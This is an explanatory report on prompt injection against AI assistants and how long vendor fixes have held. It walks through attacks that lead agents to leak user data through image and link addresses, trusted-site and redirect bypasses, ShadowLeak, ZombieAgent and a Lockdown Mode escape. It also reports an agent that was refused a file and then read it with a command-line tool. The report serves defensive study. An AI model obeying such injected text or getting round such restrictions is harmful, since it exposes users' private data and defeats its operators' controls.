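# How long fixes against prompt injection in AI assistants last

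## What is prompt injection, and what does it mean for a fix to last?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI model behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. Attacks on assistants are nearly always indirect, meaning that the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or file that the assistant will process for a user, who is the victim. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a person directly tricks a model into producing something embarrassing or forbidden. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user.

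Prompt injection mattered less when assistants could only answer questions. They can now browse the web, read a user's mail, run programs and make purchases, so a successful injection can cause unwanted actions as well as bad answers. Vendors respond to reported attacks by changing the live product. Some of these fixes, or patches, have kept working and others have not, and much of the difference comes from how a language model receives its input.

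### How outside text reaches the model

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about baking bread. The software around the model combines the operator's standing instructions with the user's request, then fetches the page and adds its text. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. It produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token.

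Now suppose the page's author, in a line that human readers will not notice, asks any AI model that summarises the page to recommend a particular brand of flour. The model receives that line in the same sequence as the user's request. Much of the time it will treat the line as part of the page and carry on with the summary. Sometimes the summary will end by recommending the flour, and the user will have no reason to suspect anything.

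Developers try to mark who wrote what by adding role tags to a modern chat model's input. These tags label each stretch of text as coming from the operator, the user, the model itself or a tool such as a web browser. The model is supposed to use text from a tool as information and never obey it as a command, but nothing in the model enforces that rule. The model learned in training to treat text according to its label, and the wording of the text also affects how the model treats it.

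In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared how role tags and wording affect whom a model takes to be speaking. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only what the tag contributes. They then applied the probes to text that read like a user's message but carried the tool tag. In four models, the probes put the probability that this text was tool output at between 9 and 20 percent, which means the models mostly represented it as the user speaking. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2 percent where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. Role tags therefore do give the model a marker of authority, but an attacker who controls the wording can often override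 it.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use databases. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. As with the bread page, trusted and untrusted text end up in one string.

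SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with blanks and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database engine interprets the command before any of that text arrives, so nothing a visitor types can become part of the command. This works for every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. He argues that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. A database treats instructions and data as different things, he says, whereas in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to put instructions first and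 marking outside text as data are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he thinks that with a language model designers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

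That argument is about guarantees, but a model without any guarantee could still resist nearly every attack it meets. Some recent results support this possibility. Anthropic reported a major improvement in resistance when it released Claude Opus 4.5, while calling prompt injection "far from a solved problem". It later reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

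These numbers are low and give readers who remember the assistants of 2023 reason to revise their views, but they don't show that the problem is solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. Attackers also reuse what works rather than choosing at random, and they can send it to a great many people.

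Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), called prompt injection unsolved at a conference in June 2026 (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). He gave much the same reason as David C, that models process a single token sequence with no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries inside it. In August OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its list for language model applications for the third time running. It advised designing the surrounding system on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary (Coker, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

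### When an injection can steal data

A planted advert for flour is a nuisance. Theft takes more, and Willison's account of what it takes has become the standard one. He calls it the lethal trifecta, a combination of three conditions:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It processes untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send information out.

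When all three conditions are met, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the assistant find private data and send it out. Sending a user's private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deal with the emails that came in overnight. One of the emails contains an injection, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. An email account can meet all three conditions by itself because it holds private messages, accepts messages from strangers and sends messages out. Other connectors, which link an assistant to a user's outside accounts, can do the same. Willison points to a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public posts by anyone, open private code and publish changes.

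This kind of theft fails if any one of the conditions is missing. Vendors have mostly tried to remove the third, a way to send the data out. Willison lists 14 products in which researchers demonstrated such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Grok and Claude's iOS app. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data took out. This choice is understandable, because the private data and the outside content make the assistant useful, while a particular outgoing route often looks dispensable. But there are many such routes. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can carry data out, and so can a link that the user clicks.

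OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar scheme with two parts. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Meta has turned the trifecta into a working rule that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session without human approval. Fogel considers both Willison's scheme and Meta's rule helpful for limiting damage but warns, in Poireault's report, that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. This is less of a contradiction than it seems if the harm is something other than theft, because an agent that can delete files needs no outgoing route to do damage.

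### Four families of defence

Defences against prompt injection fall into four families:

- Restrictions limit which outside content the assistant accepts or which links it opens, for example by checking an address against an allowlist, a list of permitted sites.
- Detectors and warning prompts try to catch injected text on its way in, or tell the model to distrust what it is about to process.
- Training changes the model itself, so that instructions in outside content carry less weight.
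- Limits enforced outside the model are ordinary software controls, such as narrow permissions, mandatory confirmations and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running programs), which still apply when an injection has succeeded.

The line between the first and fourth families is not sharp, because ordinary software often does the link checking too. But a restriction applies only to particular content or links, often because a researcher has just reported an attack that used them, while a limit of the fourth kind caps what the assistant can do whatever it has processed. For example, David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, so that an assistant working through a stranger's email would have no more power than the stranger.

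Real products combine the families. In November 2025, OpenAI listed safety training, automated monitors, user approval for certain links and sandboxing among its defences. Official advice has leaned towards the fourth family. In August 2026, the NCSC urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for AI agents, as Mascellino reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Fogel is more guarded. He has seen attacks in which an allowlist of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed.

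### What a fix stops, and for how long

The durability of a fix is the time from the day it goes live to the first publicly known bypass. A bypass is a demonstrated attack that reaches the same harmful result despite the fix. If a vendor releases a fix on 1 March and a researcher publishes the first bypass on 1 June, its durability is three months.

The definition depends on the harmful result because a fix can keep working as designed while users are no safer. On the bread page, a filter that looks for the exact sentence about flour stops only the reported attack. A better filter might also stop close variants, such as reworded versions of the same request. Stopping the whole class would mean that no text on any page could steer the assistant, which is the kind of protection a parameterised query gives a database. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker has endless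 ways to reword a request. Ye and colleagues find the same difference between narrow and broad protection within trained models. A model may refuse an injected command because it resembles attacks seen in training, or because the model detects that the text came from a web page. Only the second kind of resistance carries over to new attacks.

Vendors seldom announce which of these a fix achieves, and outsiders have trouble finding out. When a company patches a program that runs on people's own computers, the new version has a number and a date, and researchers can compare its files with the old ones. An assistant's model, standing instructions and filters mostly sit on the company's servers, where staff can change them at any time without users installing anything. That helps users, and OpenAI lists the ability to update its monitors rapidly to block new attacks as one of their strengths.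 Companies also find some of the problems they fix themselves. OpenAI shipped a security update for its ChatGPT Atlas browser after its own automated attack testing found a problem, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*. In such cases, outsiders may not have the original attack to test the fix against.

Outsiders who retry an attack can tell only roughly whether it has been fixed, because the same input does not always produce the same output. According to OpenAI, one attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. If attempts are independent, four tries at an attack like that would all fail one time in sixteen even with no fix in place. For an attack that works one time in ten, twenty tries would all fail about 12 percent of the time.

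Both the start and end dates of a fix's life are therefore uncertain. The public start date is often the day a company confirmed the fix, which may be later than the day it went live, so the fix can seem to have lasted less time than it did. The end date is the day somebody published a bypass. The fix may have failed earlier, because researchers usually report a bypass privately and wait before publishing, and criminals have no reason to publish one. Public incident counts have a related weakness. Coker reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten on recorded incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to defenders working hard enough to keep many clean attacks out of the databases. Where no bypass is public, a fix has lasted at least as long as it has been live, but outsiders rarely know how many people have tried to break it.

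## What do restrictions on outside content and links check?

Ordinary software can intervene at several points between a stranger's web page and a leak of the user's data. It can clean or scan the page before the model reads it, refuse pages from certain sources, refuse to open certain links or images, or stop and ask the user. These controls can be quick to change. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google runs the link clean-up and user confirmations for its Gemini assistant from a central set of rules. Staff can edit those rules to make "point fixes" against immediate threats, which is faster than retraining a model.

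In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are available. But a deterministic rule guarantees protection only against the attack it describes, so it matters exactly what each rule checks.

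### Cleaning and scanning the page

Human readers would not notice the line about flour on the bread page. Microsoft's examples of hidden text are white text on a white background and non-printing characters. Software can compare what a page contains with what it displays and remove such text before the model receives the page.

Attackers often don't need to hide, although this assumes they do. A user who asks for a summary of a long email thread has usually not read it. Microsoft points out that an injection can sit in a plain text file. OpenAI shows that the 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing used an email worded like routine correspondence about a company restructuring. Most of it would not have looked odd in plain view. Pictures are also a problem. In October 2025 Willison described a demonstration by the browser company Brave, in which text too faint for people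 to see in a screenshot still worked as instructions to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

Scanning examines the meaning of the text and doesn't assume that an injection is hidden. A classifier, usually a smaller model, reads each email or file and estimates whether it contains an injection. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes three possible outcomes for Gemini. If every item looks malicious, the software blocks the response. If only some do, it filters those out and Gemini works with the rest. If none do, the response goes ahead unchanged. Microsoft trained its equivalent, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it as new ones appear.

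A scanner can only work if hostile text is recognisably different from ordinary text, and OpenAI doubts that it is. It reports that scanners usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, an email that asks the reader to send an employee's details to a compliance office could be genuine or fraudulent, and most of the facts needed to tell which are not in the email. Microsoft accepts that detecting injections with certainty is still an open research problem, so it uses scanning as one layer among several.

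### Limiting what the assistant may read

A simpler approach is to control where content comes from. Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that lets Claude open web pages, which developers can restrict with a list of either permitted or blocked sites. The tool checks the site named in the address against the list before fetching anything. Permitting a site also permits its subdomains, and a developer can limit an entry to one part of a site.

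This check tests whether a site is permitted, not the words on the page. It relies on the assumption that nobody hostile can write on a permitted site, which is reasonable for a company's own product manual but doubtful for any site that carries comments, reviews or advertisements. Anthropic also warns that lookalike site names can defeat lists of permitted sites, and advises developers to audit the lists regularly.

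Lists of approved sources suit an assistant with one narrow job better than a general assistant, whose users want to ask about any page they come across. Similarly, an email assistant that ignored everyone outside an approved list would miss much of what people use email for. Organisations can instead restrict which private data the assistant can use. Microsoft lets them label sensitive files so that its Copilot assistant will not summarise them, which reduces what an attacker could steal through an injection.

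### How a web address carries data out

Most of the other restrictions deal with web addresses, because an address can hold other information besides a destination. When someone searches a recipe site for rye bread, the browser requests an address that names the site and includes the words "rye bread", which the site needs to choose its reply. The site receives the whole address and commonly records it. Reschke (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, a technical specification for the web, notes that servers are more likely to log the addresses people request than the content sent with a request.

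An injection can make the model write an address on the attacker's site, with the user's private data where search words would normally go. Once anything requests that address, the attacker can read the data in the site's log. The site doesn't have to send back anything useful, and the assistant's visible answer may contain nothing sensitive.

Clicking a link or having the assistant visit a page is enough to send the request. Images are a bigger problem because a browser requests them automatically to display them, so the data leaves without a click. Checking links and images doesn't stop data from leaving through other tools. Microsoft notes that an attacker who can see whether an assistant used a tool could learn one bit of information from that alone.

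### Content-Security-Policy and the Bing Chat fix

Browsers already had a control that could block such images. A Content-Security-Policy is a set of rules that a website sends with a page and the visitor's browser enforces. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a working draft from the web's main standards body, defines it as a mechanism for controlling which resources a page can fetch or execute. If a policy permits images from only one site, the browser will not load images from any other, as an example in MDN's *CSP* shows. The control is older than AI assistants, and the *Content Security Policy (CSP) Quick Reference Guide* presents it as a protection against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run inside somebody else's web page.

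Microsoft's Bing Chat was an early case of restricting outside content to counter prompt injection. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how hostile text in a comment or advertisement could make the assistant include an image in its answer, with data from the page and the conversation in the image's address. He reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Microsoft then introduced a policy that let the browser load images only from a few Bing sites, which Bing Chat needed for the pictures it created. Rehberger's earlier attacks stopped working, although he could not tell whether the policy was the whole fix.

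Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that this fix was in place, but his later post, Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, dates the policy to May. Both dates could be right if Microsoft switched the policy on some weeks before telling him. Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the image leak, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, and the makers of Claude, Bard, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT followed.

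Just before a browser loads something, it checks the source against the page's Content-Security-Policy. The model has no part in this decision, so no wording in an injection can change it. Outsiders can also read the policy. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* contrasts this with ChatGPT's first link check, whose exact rules outsiders could not see.

The weak point is the list of permitted sites, because the policy protects data only if none of them will pass it to an attacker. Willison records two cases where the browser enforced the policy correctly but a permitted site could still expose data. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security showed that the policy protecting Salesforce's Agentforce still permitted a domain whose registration had expired. They registered it and received customer data. Salesforce corrected the policy and added a separate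 control on the links its agent could produce. The second case, in January 2026, involved Superhuman's AI email product, whose policy permitted a Google domain that also hosts forms anyone can create, so an attacker could use a form to collect the data.

Google needs no image list because it doesn't display outside images in Gemini's answers. It checks links against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces any that look unsafe with the words "suspicious link removed". This check protects users only from sites that Google can already identify as dangerous.

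Another limit of a browser policy is that it only governs what the user's browser loads when it displays a page. When an assistant fetches a page through the vendor's servers, the policy doesn't apply, so the vendor needs a separate check. This limit matters more as assistants do more of the browsing.

### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026), by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell, describes such a check. It first gives two reasons why an alternative, a list of well-known sites that the agent may open, is not enough.

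Redirects can get a malicious link past a check that examines only the link's starting address. Many legitimate sites have addresses that immediately forward the visitor somewhere else, so a link can start on a trusted site and finish on the attacker's. Helme's *Connection Allowlist* describes a newer browser control that blocks redirects by default for much the same reason, since the server that receives a request controls where it goes next.

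OpenAI's other reason is that people visit far more than a handful of popular sites, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless pages. Spânu and Shadwell expect that people would then learn to click through warnings without thinking, including the rare one that mattered.

OpenAI checks the exact address rather than the site's reputation. It runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When ChatGPT is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that address in the crawler's records. If it finds a match, ChatGPT opens the page or loads the image. Otherwise, the software either has the agent try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

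Suppose an injection tells ChatGPT to load an image from the attacker's site, using a URL that contains the user's email address. The crawler has almost certainly never recorded this URL, because the model generated it during a private conversation, so ChatGPT will not load the image automatically. This is true even though the crawler may well have recorded the site's home page and a list of sites might include the site.

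The argument depends on the crawler being independent. If OpenAI had built its records from addresses that ChatGPT opened for users, an address containing one person's secret could have entered them and then counted as public. With an independent crawler, the software only needs to establish that the address was public independently of the user's conversation, so it doesn't have to recognise secrets. However, harmless pages that the crawler hasn't found yet also fail the check. OpenAI gives no figures in the post for how often that happens, so outsiders can't judge how far it has avoided showing too many warnings.

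*Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, a technical paper, describes the design in more detail. Discussing it on Embrace The Red, Rehberger adds that, as he understands it, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it in. He considers the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution, partly because an assistant's choice among public addresses can still reveal a little information. He also notes that it protects only products whose developers remember to use it. By March 2026 OpenAI was calling the mechanism Safe Url and applying it to pages and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. In the rare cases where the agent had been persuaded to send information out, ChatGPT would either block the transmission or show the information to the user and ask for confirmation.

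OpenAI says the check aims only to stop the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches content. Data can still leak if the user sees the warning and approves the link, or if the agent sends the data another way, such as by email. OpenAI adds that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy, keep harmful instructions out of it or stop a site from trying to manipulate the user. An injection on a public page will pass the check and can still distort the assistant's answer.

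### Two other ways to limit links

Anthropic's web fetch tool instead lets Claude open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so Claude may not construct its own. In the version that Anthropic released in September 2025, these were addresses in the user's messages, in the results of some tools, and in pages or search results that Claude had already retrieved. The tool therefore checks where Claude got an address, regardless of whether the address is public.

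Willison thought the ban on constructed addresses gave good protection against common attacks, but he noticed immediately that some permitted sources could contain text from strangers. In July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a way around the ban. The attacker's page could supply the links, so every address had appeared in the conversation, as the rule required. The links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched.

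OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people with sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June. In this mode ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages instead of judging addresses, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network for an attacker to log. Search results may be out of date, and users lose Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect an answer, and that data might still escape through connected apps or newly discovered techniques.

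### Blocking kinds of address

The opening characters of an address identify the kind of resource it leads to, such as a website or a file on the user's own computer. If an AI browser opens addresses for local files, a hostile web page may be able to direct it to the user's private documents. A block on local files, such as the one Perplexity added to Comet, stops private data from reaching the model, whereas the link checks above are meant to stop data from going out.

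Just before opening an address, the software checks what kind it is and refuses forbidden kinds, no matter who made the request. For this to work, the software has to recognise every form a request for a local file can take, and there must be no other way to read the file. The second condition is easy to overlook in products with many tools. For example, Google's coding assistant Antigravity refused by default to open files that a project had marked for exclusion. In an attack by PromptArmor that Willison described in November 2025, the model was refused access to such a file and then read it with a command-line tool, which the restriction didn't cover.

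### Asking the user first

Some restrictions make the software pause before a risky action, describe it and wait for the user's approval. When a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, it lists the events it found and asks for confirmation before removing them. In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that such steps make a product less convenient but considers them very effective against both data theft and unwanted actions.

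This check relies on a person's judgement, which depends on what the person can see. A long web address means little to most people, even when it contains their own data. OpenAI later began showing people the information itself, which they can judge. People also have to keep paying attention, and they are less likely to do so the more often harmless actions trigger requests.

Vendors try to limit approval requests by exempting actions that look safe, but they can misjudge which ones are safe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026, Willison reported that these messages could contain outside images, which leaked data when the user opened the messages.

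## How long did each link restriction in ChatGPT hold?

ChatGPT has the longest public record of link restrictions and bypasses of any assistant. It begins in early April 2023, when Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that an injection could make ChatGPT display an image with the user's data in its address. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme then, and Rehberger recalls on his blog, Embrace The Red, that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the problem when he emailed. OpenAI took more than eight months to close the leak, while Microsoft closed the same one in Bing Chat within about two months.

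### The first check, December 2023

The start date of OpenAI's first fix is unusually clear. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger extracted a consenting victim's conversation during a live demonstration and found the leak partly fixed the next morning. Willison (2023) linked to the news on 21 December.

The web version of ChatGPT began sending each image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, which classed it as safe or unsafe, before displaying the image. Willison found this "a bit weird", because OpenAI could have blocked images from all outside sites. The check covered more than the reported attack, since it applied to every image address whatever the injection said. But it still approved some images from arbitrary sites, and Rehberger couldn't work out why it approved one address and rejected another that was almost identical.

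Rehberger also got small amounts of data past the check that same morning, so the fix lasted less than a day if any leak counts as a bypass. He described this leak as slow, limited and easier for the user to notice. For about a year, the fix still stopped attackers from extracting whole conversations at once from the web version.

### Apps without the check

The restriction held only in the web version, because the app on the user's device had to request a verdict on each link and act on it. Every ChatGPT app therefore needed its own copy of the fix, and the iPhone app didn't have one. Rehberger pointed this out in December 2023 and suggested moving the check to OpenAI's servers, where it would protect every app. In 2024 OpenAI released Mac and Android apps that also lacked the fix, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The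 attack from April 2023 still worked on these apps without a bypass.

The gap became more serious when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carries over between conversations. In June 2024 Rehberger reported that a hostile web page could plant instructions in this memory that made the Mac app send the attacker everything the user typed and every reply. OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024 by extending the check, unchanged, to the Mac and iPhone apps. A web page could still write to ChatGPT's memory, but the stored instructions could no longer send conversations out through images.

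### Trusted sites that strangers could use

In early October 2024, within weeks of that fix, Rehberger reported ways to bypass the check. He presented them that December at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, and described them in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*. The check approved addresses on certain sites that OpenAI trusted. One was a cloud storage service that lets customers see a log of the requests they receive, so an attacker could become a customer and read data sent to them there. Superhuman's email product later had the same weakness.

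By the time of the conference talk, the check had held against large leaks for about a year in the web version and about three months in the Mac app.

The security company Tenable reported a different bypass on 10 December 2024. The bypass worked because the check trusted a search engine whose result links redirect to other sites. By early March 2025, Tenable had asked OpenAI for an update six times. Tenable then published *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) with the problem still unresolved.

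The bypasses that Rehberger had reported also stayed open for a long time. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how he used one to extract a user's chat history in August 2025, ten months after his report. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how a second team took secret keys from a connected Google Drive account through the same trusted storage service. In the month before his August demonstration, Rehberger had asked OpenAI several times whether a fix was coming and had heard nothing, although he noticed that the check no longer ran where users could see it.

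Rehberger dates the tightening to "around August 2025" and says it stopped the attacks he had shown at Black Hat and afterwards. It is less clear whether it also stopped Tenable's attacks, because Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), published on 5 November, includes a theft of private data from ChatGPT 5 that relied on the search engine's links, but Tenable doesn't say when it ran that test.

If OpenAI only removed a few sites from a trusted list, the tightening would have stopped only the reported attacks. Rehberger believes that OpenAI's technical paper of January 2026 describes the August measures. If he is right, OpenAI began in August to check whether an exact address was public instead of whether it trusted the site, which would also have stopped attacks through trusted sites that nobody had reported yet. But events in the autumn show that the new test can't have applied to every page ChatGPT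 opened.

### ShadowLeak and the date of its fix

The check was designed for the links and images in ChatGPT's answers. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that spends several minutes opening web pages on its own from OpenAI's servers. The security company Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses this agent could open, and on 18 June 2025 it reported an attack it named ShadowLeak.

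The attacker sends the user one email. When the user later asks Deep Research to go through their inbox, the agent follows instructions in that email, finds personal details in another message and opens a web address that contains them. The user sees nothing unusual, and an employer's network monitoring can't detect the request because it never passes through that network. The agent refused Radware's early attempts, but Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's figure of a 50% success rate seems to refer to the same attack, so the rate may have depended on the version of the email or the model.

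ShadowLeak was possible because the new feature didn't use OpenAI's existing link check. The leak in the Mac app also happened because the check didn't cover it.

In response, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as supplied, so it could not add anything to them, even when told to. This blocked much more than the reported email, because an attacker who needed ChatGPT to insert the data could not get around the restriction by rewording the injection or using another site.

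News reports often associate the fix with 3 September 2025. For example, Ynetnews reported in *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* that OpenAI "confirmed the issue had been resolved on September 3", which could be the date of either the fix or the confirmation. According to Radware's timeline, the flaw was gone in early August, with no message from OpenAI, and OpenAI acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Early August is therefore the better date for the fix, though Radware gives no exact day.

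How long a restriction appears to have held depends heavily on the start and end dates used. Radware privately reported a bypass, ZombieAgent, on 26 September 2025 and published it on 8 January 2026.

| Date taken as the start of the fix | Time to the private report | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | 7 to 8 weeks | about 5 months |
| 3 September 2025 | 23 days | about 4 months |

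A fix's durability is the time until its first public bypass, so the best estimate for this one is about five months. Counting from the confirmation date to the private report would give 23 days and make the fix look much weaker than it was. The private report still matters to users because it shows that at least one team could get around the fix within eight weeks.

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI's new rule banned the way ShadowLeak put data into an address. ZombieAgent achieved the same result without breaking that rule. Even if the assistant can only choose among ready-made addresses, an attacker who receives the requests can learn something from which ones it chose.

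This weakness had been public for more than a year. In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) wrote that in June 2024 ChatGPT already opened a web page only if its address appeared in the prompt. He showed that an injection could still extract a user's age or postal code. When he reported this through Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bug reports, the report came back as "non applicable". He predicted a "cat and mouse game" for as long as ChatGPT could open any address it received.

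The rule that followed ShadowLeak closely resembled the one Schwartzman had defeated, so a reader of his paper could have predicted how it would fail. It still made sense to close the faster route first. ShadowLeak could send much more information in a single request, while Schwartzman's method could extract only short pieces and was slow enough for a user to notice.

Three days after the first report, Radware's researcher Zvika Babo sent an improved version of the slower kind of leak that succeeded every time, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*. It worked through emails and shared files. An attacker could also make it persist, because OpenAI's rules for keeping ChatGPT's memory separate from connected accounts covered only some of the ways to combine them.

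Bugcrowd reproduced the ZombieAgent attack by 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, compared with six to eight weeks for ShadowLeak. Radware (2026) announced the discovery on 8 January, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* gives the same sequence. ZombieAgent was already fixed when the public heard of it, unlike Rehberger's and Tenable's earlier bypasses.

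### What the December 2025 fix changed

ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. ChatGPT will not open an address just because an attacker wrote it out in full in an email. The rule therefore covers both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, along with other attacks that depend on unpublished addresses.

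Ars Technica describes the rule as applying to emails, although Radware had also used files. In a post on 28 January 2026, OpenAI described a broader version that applies the public-address test whenever an agent is about to open an address automatically. OpenAI called the work "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix", but did not say in the post when each part of ChatGPT began to use the test.

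Rehberger's assessment a few days later was favourable, with reservations. The choice of which public addresses to request can still reveal information, and he notes that OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper. This is a smaller version of the leak he found on the first morning in December 2023, so by a strict count this restriction, too, held for no time at all. He suggests that OpenAI could reduce the leak further by stopping an agent from requesting the same address repeatedly in one session, though a little information would still get through.

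Rehberger nevertheless calls the check "a significant improvement", mainly because attacks now have to be more complex. In 2024 an attacker needed only an account on one trusted site, and in the autumn of 2025 a list of addresses in an email was enough. Now the attacker also needs pages that OpenAI's crawler has already recorded, and can learn only which of them the agent opened. He also welcomes the publication of the design, which lets outsiders examine the reasoning and look for exceptions after two years of guessing the rules from verdicts on individual links.

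The record supports his worry that OpenAI's developers may not always use the check. The iPhone, Mac and Android apps and Deep Research all leaked data because the check didn't cover them. Only some of the attacks in this history had to defeat the check.

### Attacks published since January 2026

Yang, Na and Choi (2026) may have bypassed the new check. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, they tested whether a web page could make ChatGPT 5.2 reveal information about a user. On 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI's post, their server logged a request with a made-up user's date of birth in the address. That address should have failed a test for public addresses.

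The log shows that the request arrived but not why ChatGPT made it. OpenAI may not yet have applied the test to that part of the product, or an exception may have let the address through. The December rule, as reported, wouldn't have applied, because the instructions came from a web page and not an email. The experiment was a proof of concept, so it gives no success rate for the leak. In a separate test on ChatGPT 5.3, the paper reports that a new technique hijacked the assistant's task in 121 of 168 attempts, but an attempt could count as a success without leaking any data. If the February request got past the January check, the first public bypass came in May 2026, less than four months after OpenAI described the design.

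Other evidence is more favourable to OpenAI. *The Framing Gap* (August 2026) compared ChatGPT with an OpenAI model that developers can use without the surrounding product. Attacks extracted a secret from the bare model in up to 100 percent of trials and from ChatGPT in none of 48, though a true success rate of up to about 6 percent is still plausible with that few trials. The experimenters could not see inside ChatGPT, so they don't credit the link check or any other particular defence. The comparison does show that tests on a bare model can greatly overstate the risk to people using the finished product.

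In 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode, the stricter setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests. ChatGPT's preview of web pages written in a chat could open a window outside its usual sandbox. Lockdown Mode's limits didn't apply to that window, so an attacker could use it to send out chat data. In the desktop app, this required no click from the user. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September and that the details became public on 5 November.

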